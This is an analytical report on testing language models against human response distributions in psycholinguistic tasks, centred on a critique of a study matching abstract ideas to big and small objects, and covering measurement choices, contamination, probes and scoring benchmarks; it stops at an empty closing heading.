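# Comparing language models with people on metaphor and word-association tasks as a test of understanding

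## What it means to test a language model with a psychology experiment

Psycholinguistics is the branch of psychology that studies how people use and understand language. Much of its evidence about word meaning comes from asking many people simple questions, such as which of two animals is larger, which word comes to mind after *post*, or which object best completes a metaphor. Researchers now give the same tasks to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. These human-model comparisons examine how closely a model's pattern of answers matches people's. Some researchers want to know whether models could replace human participants in cheap pilot studies. Others hope to learn about the human mind from where the patterns agree. Much of the interest, though, comes from the question of whether a model that answers like a person also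 understands the words.

### An item with no right answer

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, gave 74 people and a range of language models questions of the form "Which metaphor do you find most fitting? To roar is like a(n)..." Participants had to pick one of three objects. An invented example with a tower, a chair and a pearl as the options can help show what such a question can measure.

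Someone asked to match *roar* with a tower, a chair or a pearl may choose the tower because both are big, or the pearl because the word made them think of the sea. Neither choice is a mistake, because the meaning of *roar* doesn't determine an answer. Researchers therefore count how many people choose each option instead of using an answer key. If 50 out of 100 people pick the tower, 26 the chair and 24 the pearl, the item's response distribution, the share of answers each option receives, is 50/26/24. A model can be judged by how close it comes to that distribution, but not by whether it gets the item right.

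In this forced-choice format, participants must pick one of the listed options, even if they like none of them. With three options, random picking would put 33.3% on each, the chance level. A share well above that suggests that something about the option attracts people. Shares near a third are harder to interpret, because they could mean that nobody has a preference or that similar numbers of people prefer each option.

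In the metaphor "lawyers are sharks", the topic is what the speaker describes (lawyers) and the vehicle is what the speaker likens it to (sharks). The roar item supplies a topic and asks for a vehicle. Strictly, it asks for a simile, because it uses the word "like", and some psychologists think the difference matters. *Differences between Metaphors and Similes* describes two competing theories. In one, people understand "some lawyers are sharks" as a shortened form of "some lawyers are like sharks". In the other, "sharks" names a whole class of vicious, predatory creatures in the metaphor but names the fish in the simile.

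In a word-association task, the participant reads a cue, such as *post*, and gives the first word that comes to mind, perhaps *letter* or *work*, rather than choosing from a list of options. This task has no right answer either, and no simple chance level, since almost any word could follow.

### How psychologists build such a task

One item shows very little, since people might pick the tower just because it is the more familiar word or comes first. Psychologists therefore write many items and match the options on everything except the feature under study. Yao and colleagues, for example, offered objects whose names had the same number of letters and were about equally common. They also excluded objects whose names were too close in meaning to the idea. If *ocean* replaced *tower*, people could choose it because oceans roar, without thinking about size.

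Researchers compare conditions, which are versions of the task that differ in one feature. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran twelve classic experiments on ChatGPT and the smaller Vicuna. One experiment used the cue *post*. People give more job-related associates to *post* if they have recently read "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm" than if the sentence had *job* in its place. The two sentences differ by a single word, so a difference in the associates must come from that word. ChatGPT gave job-related associates 53% of the time after the *post* sentences, 38% after the *job* sentences and 33% after neither. Vicuna did so 32%, 19% and 15% of the time.

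Both models thus show the human effect, but at quite different levels. A model "replicates" a human result here if the difference between conditions points the same way as in people and is statistically reliable, even if its percentages differ from theirs. This can be a low bar. For example, people tend to match round-sounding invented words such as *bouba* with round shapes. Vicuna chose the round shape for 38% of round-sounding words and 32% of spiky-sounding ones, and with 1,000 runs per item, that six-point gap was enough to count as a replication. By this standard, ChatGPT replicated the human pattern in ten of the twelve experiments and Vicuna in seven.

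Researchers sort words into conditions using norms, which are published average ratings or answers from many people. The Glasgow Norms give ratings of 5,553 English words on nine scales, including semantic size, which is how big the thing or idea a word names feels to people. The scale covers abstract words as well as objects, and *love* is rated big and *hush* small. Researchers can also use norms to make two features of an item agree or conflict. *Semantic Size of Abstract Concepts* describes an experiment by Rubinsten and Henik in which people saw pairs of animal names in different type sizes and judged which was larger. They were faster when type size and meaning agreed, as in *ant-LION* (a congruent pair), than when they conflicted, as in *ANT-lion* (an incongruent pair).

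### What counts as a model's answer

A person who picks the tower leaves one piece of data, the pick. A model leaves several, and they can disagree.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, gives the example of *picture*, which is one token, and *picnic*, which is two, "pic" and "nic". Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3) comes next. The software then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

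If the prompt labels the options 1, 2 and 3, a researcher can read off the probabilities of those three labels. These are the token probabilities of the options. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the draw. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Below 1, the likeliest option gains at the expense of the others. At 0 the software always takes the likeliest one.

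Suppose a model gives the tower 0.60, the chair 0.30 and the pearl 0.10 for the roar item. All the numbers here are invented.

| What the researcher records | Tower | Chair | Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 1 | | chosen | |
| Token probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shares over 100 runs, temperature 1 | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Shares over 100 runs, temperature 0.5 | 79% | 19% | 2% |
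| Shares over 100 runs, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shares among 100 people | 50% | 26% | 24% |

The single answer is the chair, which the model will give three times in ten. A researcher who stopped there would report that the model disagrees with most people, but the token probabilities put the tower first, as people do. The shares at temperature 1 approximate those probabilities, and with 100 runs the tower's share can easily be off by five points. At temperature 0.5 the model's answers favor the tower far more strongly than people's do, and at 0 the shares no longer show how close the chair came. The model is the same in every row, so a claim that it agrees with people is hard to interpret without knowing which of these data the researchers compared with the human shares.

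Practical limits partly determine which data researchers can get. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) points out that most companies selling access to models reveal only the few highest token probabilities. If an answer option is several tokens long, its probability has to be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. Many recent models also write out some reasoning before they answer, so the probability of "1" at the end depends on that reasoning. Repeated runs avoid these problems but cost more, so researchers limit how many they do. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws five answers at temperature 0.7. Five answers can only give shares in steps of 20%, so they can't reproduce a human pattern of 50/26/24, however humanlike the model is.

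Both kinds of data tend to show less variety than people's answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that probabilities read from the model are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human distributions are. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogGym*, a large collection of psychology experiments for testing models, that repeated runs also varied very little. They therefore also asked each model to state a distribution directly, such as "50% would choose the tower". This is a further kind of data, and it can differ greatly from the runs. When researchers repeatedly asked a Llama model to name one flight destination, nearly all the answers were the same place, but when they asked it once for a whole distribution, it listed 34 or 35 destinations.

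*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models tended to come closer to the human distribution of answers when they stated a distribution directly than when one was built from repeated prompting. Models trained specially on data from behavioural experiments showed the reverse, and one of them, Centaur, came second on repeated prompting and last on stated distributions. A plausible reading is that describing how a group answers and answering like one of its members are different skills. If so, a stated distribution is evidence about what a model can report of people, and weaker evidence about how it responds to the item itself.

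Each kind of data also yields its own confidence measure, a number meant to show how sure a person or model is. It might be the favourite option's lead in the shares, the token probability of the chosen answer, or a rating the participant gives. In the table above, the tower's lead over the chair ranges from 25 to 100 points, depending on the row.

### Would the same test give the same result again?

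Test-retest reliability is how closely the answers agree when researchers give the same test twice. With people, the second sitting comes days or weeks later and shows whether a trait is stable. A model normally carries nothing over from one session to the next, so repeating a prompt measures how much its answers vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on that variation. Repeated runs are needed even at temperature 0. Conde and colleagues note that commercial models' answers can still vary slightly at that setting, and a company may also update a model without notice.

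The order of the questions also matters. If a researcher asks them all in one conversation, the model predicts later answers from text that includes the earlier ones. Conde and colleagues recommend a fresh query for every item. They suggest checking lists by running them in two different orders, since a correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings probably means the items are affecting one another.

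A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures, and a reliable test may not be valid. A model that always picked the first option would be perfectly reliable, but its answers would show nothing about whether it understood metaphor. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives less artificial examples, including some models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". In another example, one set of apparently humanlike moral preferences in GPT models was as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles.

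### Contamination

A model's training data may also contain the test items or people's answers to them, which is called contamination. This is a serious worry for tasks from psychology, because psychologists publish their materials so that others can repeat the work. The Glasgow Norms, for example, have been public since 2019, and a model that learned from a copy of them could place *love* among the big words from memory.

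*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could reproduce questionnaire items accurately, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. For most models, nobody outside the company can check directly whether the questionnaires were in the training data, because the data are secret.

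Researchers can test indirectly whether a model is relying on memory of the test items by changing their wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier work, and the similarity between human and model ratings fell significantly, by an amount that varied across models. The drop could mean that the earlier agreement rested partly on memory, or that the models had never seen the scenarios and simply react to small changes of wording differently from people. In either case, agreement on the original wording was a poor guide to agreement on new items.

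### Scoring well, answering as people do, understanding

Reports of these experiments often do not distinguish between three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model scores well, that it answers as people do, and that it understands.

Showing that a model scores well requires an answer key. Some language tasks have one, though researchers dispute what high accuracy on a comprehension test shows. The roar item has no answer key, so "the model did well on the metaphor task" can only mean that its choices resembled those of some group of people.

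Answering as people do can even require making mistakes. One of the experiments by Cai and colleagues asked in which comic strip Snoopy, "a black and white cat", appears. Snoopy is a dog, but people often miss the error. They notice it more often when the question has *mouse* instead of *cat*. ChatGPT pointed out the error in 13% of the *cat* questions and 17% of the *mouse* ones. The researchers counted this as humanlike, though the same answers would be a bad result on a test of careful reading.

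Wu and colleagues ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured the fit between average human and model answers with $R^2$, the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect fit. The best model reached 0.59 on experiments in text, while comparing people with other people gave 0.93. Newer and larger models fit better, but these gains were much slower than the same models' gains on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

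The claim that a model understands is the hardest to support, because these tasks were never meant to test it. A psychologist who asks 74 adults about *roar* assumes they know the word and wants to find out what they associate with it. A participant who picks the pearl counts as understanding *roar* just as well as one who picks the tower. We can't assume that a model knows the word, and matching the human shares isn't enough to show that it does, since a model could also match them by recalling norms or following habits of wording. Yao and colleagues nevertheless treat closer agreement with human choices as better "understanding" of semantic size, particularly for multimodal models, which learn from images as well as text. Their matching of word length, frequency and association does help support this claim, because it rules out some simpler explanations.

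Asking the model to explain its choice does little to show how it made that choice. Conde and colleagues warn that the model may give a textbook account of what should matter, regardless of what produced the answer.

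## Matching abstract ideas to big and small objects

The question about roaring comes from a psychological puzzle about why people rate *truth* as big and *humble* as small, although neither has a measurable size. Theories of embodied cognition offer one explanation, which is that people think about abstract things by drawing on what they have seen, felt and done. On that view, the bigness of truth is related to the bigness of physical objects such as spaceships. Yao, Taylor and Sereno (2022), in *What can size tell us about abstract conceptual processing?*, tested this with 110 forced-choice questions like the one about roaring. People tended to match big ideas with big objects and small ideas with small ones.

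Bo Yao led that experiment. The 2025 study with language models, which this report has so far called Yao and colleagues, has a different first author, Yao Yao.

### From 110 questions to 512

Yao and colleagues thought 110 questions were too few for testing models, so they built a larger set from the Glasgow Norms. About 33 people rated each word in the norms, according to *Machine individuality* (2026), which collects similar ratings from newer models. On the seven-point concreteness scale, the researchers counted words rated above 5 as concrete and those below 3 as abstract. On the size scale, they counted words above 5 as big, those from 3.5 to 4.5 as medium, and those below 3 as small. They excluded words that fell between these ranges.

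The researchers used 128 abstract words, 64 big ones such as *freedom* and 64 small ones such as *hush*. They paired each big word with a small one and found four triplets of objects for each pair. Two of the triplets contained a big, a medium and a small object. In the other two, the size ratings of all three objects were within 0.3 of a point of each other. Both words in a pair appeared with the same four triplets, which makes 64 × 2 × 4 = 512 questions, half with varying sizes and half with matched ones.

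Using the same triplets for the big and small ideas is the best feature of the design. If a spaceship is simply a more appealing answer than a mug, it will attract choices for both ideas, so only a difference in its share of choices between the two ideas suggests an effect of size.

Yao and colleagues matched the names of the objects for length and for frequency in the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American English from 1961. They measured closeness of meaning with LLM2Vec, which turns each word into a list of 4,096 numbers, giving similar lists to words with similar meanings. They allowed a cosine similarity of at most 0.6 between an object and either idea, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

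On the strength of these controls, the paper says that frequency, length and semantic association can't explain the results. That is too strong, because the controls are fairly loose:

- Two words could differ in frequency by up to 2 on a logarithmic scale. The paper doesn't name the base, but a gap of 2 is a factor of about 7 with natural logarithms and 100 with base 10.
- The similarity rule is only a ceiling. A big object at 0.55 and a small one at 0.20 could sit in the same triplet, and the first would then have a head start that has nothing to do with size.
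- Equal letters don't mean equal sounds. de Zubicaray, Arciuli and colleagues (2023), in *Non-arbitrary mappings between size and sound of English words*, predicted about 20% of the variation in Glasgow size ratings from the form of the words alone. In their model an extra syllable goes with 0.36 more points of size and an extra letter with only 0.07. Someone who picked objects whose names sounded like the idea could therefore seem to be matching sizes.

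A bigger gap is that Yao and colleagues didn't match the words for emotional arousal. *Love* and a spaceship are both big, but they are also both exciting, and the earlier paper *Semantic Size of Abstract Concepts* linked bigger ideas to stronger arousal. Yao and colleagues know about this link, since their shopping experiment depends on it.

The 74 human participants came through an online questionnaire platform and took about 20 minutes. Answering all 512 questions in that time would leave about 2.3 seconds for each, so each person probably answered only some of them; the paper does not report how many. The participants received examples and prompts both in English and in their native languages. If the object names were also translated, matching the English words for length did not control for word length among participants who read the translations.

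The researchers tested models from six families (GPT, Yi, Qwen, Mistral, Vicuna and Llama) and averaged ten runs of each. With varying triplets, each model's shares for big ideas are therefore based on 128 questions and 1,280 answers, as are its shares for small ideas.

### What people and models chose

For big ideas, people chose the big object 48.53% of the time. For small ideas, they chose the small object 40.63% of the time, less than seven percentage points more often than the big one. The table shows these percentages alongside those of five models. LLaVA-Vicuna-7B is a version of Vicuna-7B further trained on images. The last column in each half is a certainty score, C, explained in the next part.

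| | Big ideas: big / medium / small object | C | Small ideas: big / medium / small object | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.53 / 26.38 / 25.08 | 15.20 | 33.97 / 25.40 / 40.63 | 7.30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (text only) | 49.53 / 26.09 / 24.38 | 16.20 | 24.53 / 26.72 / 48.75 | 15.42 |
| GPT-4o | 50.47 / 28.28 / 21.25 | 17.14 | 26.41 / 30.63 / 42.97 | 9.64 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat (text only) | 41.41 / 28.05 / 30.55 | 8.07 | 42.97 / 29.69 / 27.34 | 9.64 |
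| Vicuna-7B (text only) | 33.28 / 32.73 / 33.98 | 0.65 | 34.61 / 34.38 / 31.02 | 1.28 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 37.50 / 28.91 / 33.59 | 4.17 | 29.30 / 32.34 / 38.36 | 5.03 |

For big ideas, GPT-3.5-turbo comes within about a percentage point of people on every object, but for small ideas it exaggerates the human pattern. Qwen-7B-Chat tends to choose the big object whatever the idea. Vicuna-7B stays close to chance, with every share within 2.4 points of a third. That is too little to support the "inverse tendency" Yao and colleagues see in it, because a share would have a standard error of 1.3 points even if all 1,280 answers were independent, and nearer 4 if the model repeated itself on every run.

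The medium object is unpopular with people in both halves of the table, which may be due to how it got its label. For 27% of Glasgow words, the size ratings have a standard deviation above 1.5. De Zubicaray and colleagues point out that this kind of disagreement is most common for words whose average rating is in the middle of the scale. Some of the "medium" objects may therefore be things that half the raters found big and the other half small.

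Because both ideas in a pair met the same triplets, the shares also allow a simple calculation that the paper doesn't make. Take the big object's share for big ideas and subtract its share for small ideas. Then do the same for the small object the other way round, and average the two:

$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(P_{\text{big}}^{\text{big idea}} - P_{\text{big}}^{\text{small idea}}) + (P_{\text{small}}^{\text{small idea}} - P_{\text{small}}^{\text{big idea}})\big]$$

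A participant who always picks the big object has a shift of 0, and so does one who picks at random. People have a shift of 15.1 points. On the 110 older questions, where the paper lists human shares of 49/26/25 for big ideas and 30/25/46 for small ones, their shift is 20. Changing the questions, and probably the participants, therefore moved the human result by about five points, so smaller differences between a model and people may not mean much.

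The matched triplets are the control. When all three objects have the same rated size, size can't guide the choice, and a triplet's shares ought to look much the same for the big idea as for the small one. They don't quite. People chose the first word of the triplet 39.87% of the time for big ideas and 30.56% for small ones, a change of nine points. The big object in the varying triplets changed by less than fifteen. GPT-4o's answers to the matched triplets moved in the same direction, from 39.84% to 27.81%. Some of this may be chance, but it looks as if something other than rated size ties particular ideas to particular objects, for people and for at least one good model, and the controls let it through. The 110 older questions look cleaner, with 34% and 31% for the same comparison. (The certainty scores in that row of the paper don't follow from its shares, so it contains a misprint somewhere.)

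### The certainty score

Yao and colleagues use C to show "how certain" people and models were. They define it as the largest of the three shares minus their average:

$$C = \max(P_{\text{big}}, P_{\text{middle}}, P_{\text{small}}) - \text{avg}(P_{\text{big}}, P_{\text{middle}}, P_{\text{small}})$$

The three shares add up to 100%, so their average is always 33.33%, and C is the top share minus that average. For people and big ideas, C is 48.53 − 33.33 = 15.20. C ranges from 0, when the shares are equal, to 66.67, when every answer is the same.

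This is a poor measure of certainty because the shares pool all the questions. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to a given question, and picks the big object in half the questions, the medium one in a quarter and the small one in a quarter. Suppose a second model answers every question with a random draw at odds of 50/25/25. Both have a C of 16.67, although the second is not far from guessing. Measuring how sure a model is about *roar* would require the shares for *roar* alone, or the token probabilities.

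C also doesn't show which object a model prefers. For small ideas, GPT-4o and Qwen-7B-Chat have the same score, 9.64, which is above people's 7.30. GPT-4o's score comes from choosing the small object in 42.97% of its answers, while Qwen-7B-Chat's comes from choosing the big object equally often. The paper describes C as the strength of a model's preference for "the correct choice", but the formula doesn't take into account which choice is correct.

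A C above zero also doesn't mean much on its own, because one of three shares will nearly always be above a third, even if only by chance. In the matched triplets, where rated size can't guide the choice, people's C for big ideas is 6.54, almost as high as their 7.30 for small ideas in the varying triplets.

C can also understate a model's sensitivity to size. For small ideas, Yi-34B-Chat has a lower C than the smaller Yi-6B-Chat (2.60 against 4.64), even though the paper reports that larger models consistently score higher. Yet Yi-34B-Chat is the more sensitive of the two, with a shift of 12.9 against 5.1. Qwen-VL-max, a large multimodal model, appears to have almost no size preference for big ideas, with a C of 2.29, because it favors small objects in general. Its shift is 14.9, nearly the same as people's.

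### Does training on images bring models closer to people?

Yao and colleagues mainly argue that multimodal training is "crucial" for a humanlike understanding of size. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-max choose with more certainty than the text-only GPT-3.5 and Qwen-7B, but the scores don't support this. GPT-4o is less than a point ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo for big ideas and almost six points behind for small ones. Qwen-VL-max is behind Qwen-7B-Chat for big ideas. It is ahead for small ideas, but there Qwen-7B-Chat tended to choose the wrong object.

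The better evidence comes from the eight pairs in which the researchers could test both a text-only model and a version of it trained further on images. The shifts for these pairs are as follows, compared with 15.1 for people.

| Text-only model | Shift | Image-trained version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | −2.1 | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 6.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.8 | LLaVA-Vicuna-13B | 8.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.7 | CogVLM2 | 6.2 |
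| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.7 | MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5 | 23.2 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 5.1 | Yi-VL-6B | 10.5 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 12.9 | Yi-VL-34B | 17.2 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | −2.4 | Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 12.0 |

The results clearly give the claim some support. Seven of the eight image-trained versions have a larger shift than the model they started from. Vicuna and Llama hardly respond to size, while their image-trained versions respond somewhat. The gains for those models are much the same on the 110 older questions.

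Image training did not bring every model closer to people. It moved Mistral slightly further away and took Yi-34B from about two points below people to about two points above. Qwen-VL-Chat's score stayed near zero because its preference for the big object was almost as strong for small ideas (45.39%) as for big ones (47.66%). MiniCPM and CogVLM2 both started from Llama 3 but scored 23.2 and 6.2, so the kind of image training seems to matter at least as much as whether a model had any.

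Some text-only models also do well. GPT-3.5-turbo has a shift of 24.7, larger than GPT-4o's 22.9 and well beyond people's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image training, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also differ in age, training text and probably size, and OpenAI has published no text-only version of GPT-4o. The paper's appendix has another example. On the 110 older questions, Qwen-7B-Chat has a shift of about 0, while its text-only successor, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, has a shift of 20.8, close to people's 20. The difference between these two versions of a text-only model is as large as any that image training made in the eight pairs.

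That matters because image training also gives the model more practice with text and with following instructions, since the pictures come with captions, questions and answers. Either kind of practice could explain why a model that had been choosing almost at random began to choose sensibly.

*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) tried to isolate the contribution of pictures by training two matched small language models on text alone. One began with representations of some words that came from pictures of the things they name, and the other did not. The pictures' influence was still detectable at the end of training, and the first model did better on the training task for the words that had pictures. Words without pictures began with random representations, as usual. Most abstract words are presumably in that group, so it's hard to see how *love* would benefit except indirectly.

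*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that two large models trained only on images pick up relations between written words. Most of their training pictures were public Instagram posts, which often contain writing, and the paper leaves open whether the models learned from the scenes or from the writing. It also leaves open what such models learn about abstract meaning, which is the kind needed for *freedom* and *hush*.

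Yao and colleagues go on to infer that people, too, need more than language to develop their cognitive abilities. They treat text-only models as "brains in a vat", a stand-in for an experiment that nobody could ethically run on children. But GPT-3.5-turbo is a text-only model, and it matched ideas to objects by size more sharply than the 74 people did. A defender could fairly answer that people with eyes and hands wrote all the text it learned from, but then a text-only model was never cut off from human experience in the way the argument needs.

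### Looking for size inside the models

In a second study, Yao and colleagues dropped the metaphors and looked for information about size in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a word. They gave the model a word, recorded the output of each attention head (one of the many small components in every layer of the network) and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the word was labeled big or small. If a probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about size. They used the 128 abstract words and 256 concrete words, half labeled big and half small, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

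The 30% of abstract words used for testing comes to about 38 words, so each word changes the accuracy by 2.6 points. In four of the seven pairs of models, the image-trained version beat the text-only one by less than a point. The largest gain was from 50.75% for Llama 3 to 57.99% for CogVLM2, or about three words. The researchers averaged over ten runs, which reduces some of the random variation but doesn't add any words.

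The paper also reports ROC AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random big word above a random small one. By this measure, the image-trained version did worse on abstract words in four of the seven pairs. Mistral has an accuracy of 48.50%, below the 50% expected from guessing, but an AUC of 70.40, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The firmest result is that the probes did better on concrete words than on abstract ones for every model, as one would expect if the size of a spaceship is easier to learn than the size of love.

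What I find most telling in these numbers would be easy to miss, so it deserves stating plainly: the probes and the metaphors disagree.

Qwen-7B-Chat, whose choices of objects didn't depend on size, has the highest probe accuracy, 64.12% on abstract words and 75.20% on concrete ones. Mistral has the lowest, although the text-only Mistral matched ideas to objects about as well as people did. Yao and colleagues call Mistral's low accuracy consistent with its results on the metaphor task, but only the image-trained Mistral had trouble with that task, and only with small ideas. A model can evidently contain information about size that it doesn't use when it picks a metaphor. It is harder to believe that a model could use information about size that no probe can find, so Mistral's low accuracy suggests that the probes were weak.

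Image training may also work by narrowing that gap between having information and using it. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared matched pairs of models, with and without image training, on text-only questions that depend on knowing what kind of thing something is, such as that a robin is a bird. The image-trained models often did better, but when the researchers tested the knowledge itself, they found no significant difference. Image training had helped the models apply what they already knew. The Vicuna-7B pair fits this reading well. Image training barely changed its probe accuracy on abstract words, from 57.92% to 58.14%, but its shift on the metaphors went from −2.1 to 6.5.

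### Shopping titles

The third study tested whether models are more likely to pick products with "bigger" titles. Yao and colleagues took 200 products from WebShop, a collection of more than a million Amazon listings, and had GPT-4o rewrite each title in three ways: an ordinary polish, an eye-catching version and a version meant to be semantically big. A model then chose among four versions of the same product that differed only in title. Random picking would select each version 25% of the time.

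Given only text, GPT-4o picked the semantically big title 47.80% of the time and the original 7.90%. Given only an image of the page, it picked the big title 25.25% of the time, about chance. Yao and colleagues conclude that larger semantic size attracts models, especially image-trained ones, and that image-trained models become "emotionally engaged" in the decision. Their paired comparisons don't support the claim about image training, since the image-trained model picked the big title more often than its text-only counterpart in only three of the eight pairs when given only text.

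Size may not explain the models' choices. The average rated size of the words in the titles rose only from 3.83 in the originals to 4.05 in the semantically big versions, on a seven-point scale. Rewriting a title to sound big is also likely to change its tone, length and number of selling points. GPT-4o wrote all the new titles, so it may have favored its own style when choosing. No people did the task, so the comparison with human shoppers rests on earlier research about clickbait. The study does support a practical warning that the wording of a title can sway a model that shops on someone's behalf.

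### Old models

All the models in the three studies date from 2023 and 2024, and there seems to be no published rerun of the 512 questions on newer ones. Later work is related but doesn't settle how newer models would do. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared models with people on seven of the nine Glasgow scales, but not on size. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looks at abstract concepts more broadly and concludes that models ground the meaning of these concepts differently from people.

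Newer models would probably respond to size more reliably than Vicuna or Qwen-7B-Chat did, but that might not make them more like people. People do prefer the matching object, but only mildly. About half the time, they gave a big idea an object that wasn't big. In 2024, the size of the idea already shifted the choices of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and MiniCPM much more than it shifted people's, and telling the models to consider the idea's semantic size pushed most of them further in the same direction.

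## Scoring a model by how far its answers lie from people's

People match small ideas with small objects only slightly more often than with big ones. GPT-3.5-turbo shares this preference but shows it much more strongly. Whether the model counts as humanlike depends on whether a study scores the strength of a preference or, as many do, only its direction.

In all twelve of their experiments, Cai and colleagues counted a model as passing if its answers differed between conditions in the same direction as people's had. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they filed the design and analysis plan before collecting data. They collected no new human answers and used averages from earlier studies instead.

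In one experiment, the models had to continue sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because..." or "Gary feared Anna because...". People tend to attribute the cause to Gary after *scared* and to Anna after *feared*. ChatGPT continued with a pronoun referring to the person named second in 95% of the sentences with verbs like *feared* and in none of those with verbs like *scared*. It would also have passed the test if these rates had been 60% and 40%.

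Two gaps of the same size can also lead to different verdicts. ChatGPT chose the shorter of two words, such as *math* over *mathematics*, 26% of the time when the sentence already hinted at the meaning and 20% when it didn't. People also choose the shorter word more often after such a hint, but ChatGPT failed the test because its gap was not statistically reliable. Vicuna passed the test with round and spiky shapes, where its gap was also six points.

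### Two distances

A researcher who wants to know how much two response distributions differ needs a distance. Total variation distance is the simplest. For each option, take the gap between the two shares, ignore its sign, add up the gaps and halve the total. If $p_i$ is people's share for option $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's, then

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the split among people. In the invented roar item, people split 50/26/24 and the model's 100 runs at temperature 1 split 57/32/11. The gaps are 7, 6 and 13 points, and the distance is half their sum, 13 points. At temperature 0 the model always picks the tower, and the distance is 50 points.

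Jensen-Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions, $m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i + q_i)$, and then measures how far each lies from that average:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the people or from the model, and shows you only the answer. The divergence is the average number of bits of information you gain about the coin toss from seeing the answer.

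Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between a model's answers and people's, so small gaps barely affect it. The roar item's 13-point gap gives a divergence of 0.02, while the 50-point gap gives 0.31. The choice of measure can therefore change how closely a model seems to match people. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers to a security survey with people's. Agreement looked consistently better under Jensen-Shannon divergence than under a chi-square distance, where it dropped sharply for most models.

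### How HLB turns free answers into a score

For *HLB*, a "humanlikeness benchmark", Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reused ten of the twelve experiments and collected new answers from people, which Cai and colleagues had lacked. They recruited 2,205 native English speakers online and kept 1,905 after checks on attention and effort. Each person saw only one item from each experiment, so earlier items from the same task could not influence their answers. Each item received an average of about 24 to 96 human answers, depending on the experiment. The researchers also collected 100 answers per item from each of 20 models (their table of scores lists 21).

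Many of the answers are free text, which must be sorted into categories before the share of answers in each can be calculated. English speakers tend to hear names ending in a vowel as female, so continuations of "Although Pelcra was sick..." are sorted by whether they treat Pelcra as a woman or a man. Continuations of "The patient showed..." are sorted by whether they follow the pattern of "the nurse his hand" or "his hand to the nurse". Duan and colleagues wrote a program to sort the answers, using a grammar parser for sentence structure and text patterns for the rest. On 20,953 human answers, its labels agreed almost perfectly with hand labels (a kappa of 0.993, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

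For each item, the share of answers in each category gives one distribution for people and one for the model. The item's score is 1 minus the divergence between the two distributions, and the table shows this score multiplied by 100. The researchers average the item scores within each experiment, then average the ten experiment scores.

Llama-3.1-70B came top with 66.5, GPT-4o scored 58.6 and GPT-3.5-turbo 58.3, and the lowest score was 47.9. Those rankings are history now, since every model in the list dates from 2024 or earlier. The finding that has lasted is that newer models weren't always closer to people. Mistral-7B fell from 62.8 to 52.5 between its first and third versions. (Anyone who looks up the scores should know that the table swaps the headings for syntax and meaning.)

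In the word-association task with *post*, no model scored above 26, and GPT-4o scored 2. Duan and colleagues point to an exaggerated priming effect. After a sentence using *post* for a job, 20% of people gave a job-related associate, against 52% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers. That difference is large, but it can't produce the model's score of 6. A 20/80 split and a 52/48 split have a divergence of 0.08, which gives a score of 92. Even if people and the model had disagreed on every item as much as those averages allow, the score could hardly have fallen below 28. HLB's scores must be based on something more detailed than whether an answer was job-related, perhaps the associated words themselves. In that case, the low scores mostly show that the models and people came up with different words.

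### How closely people agree with people

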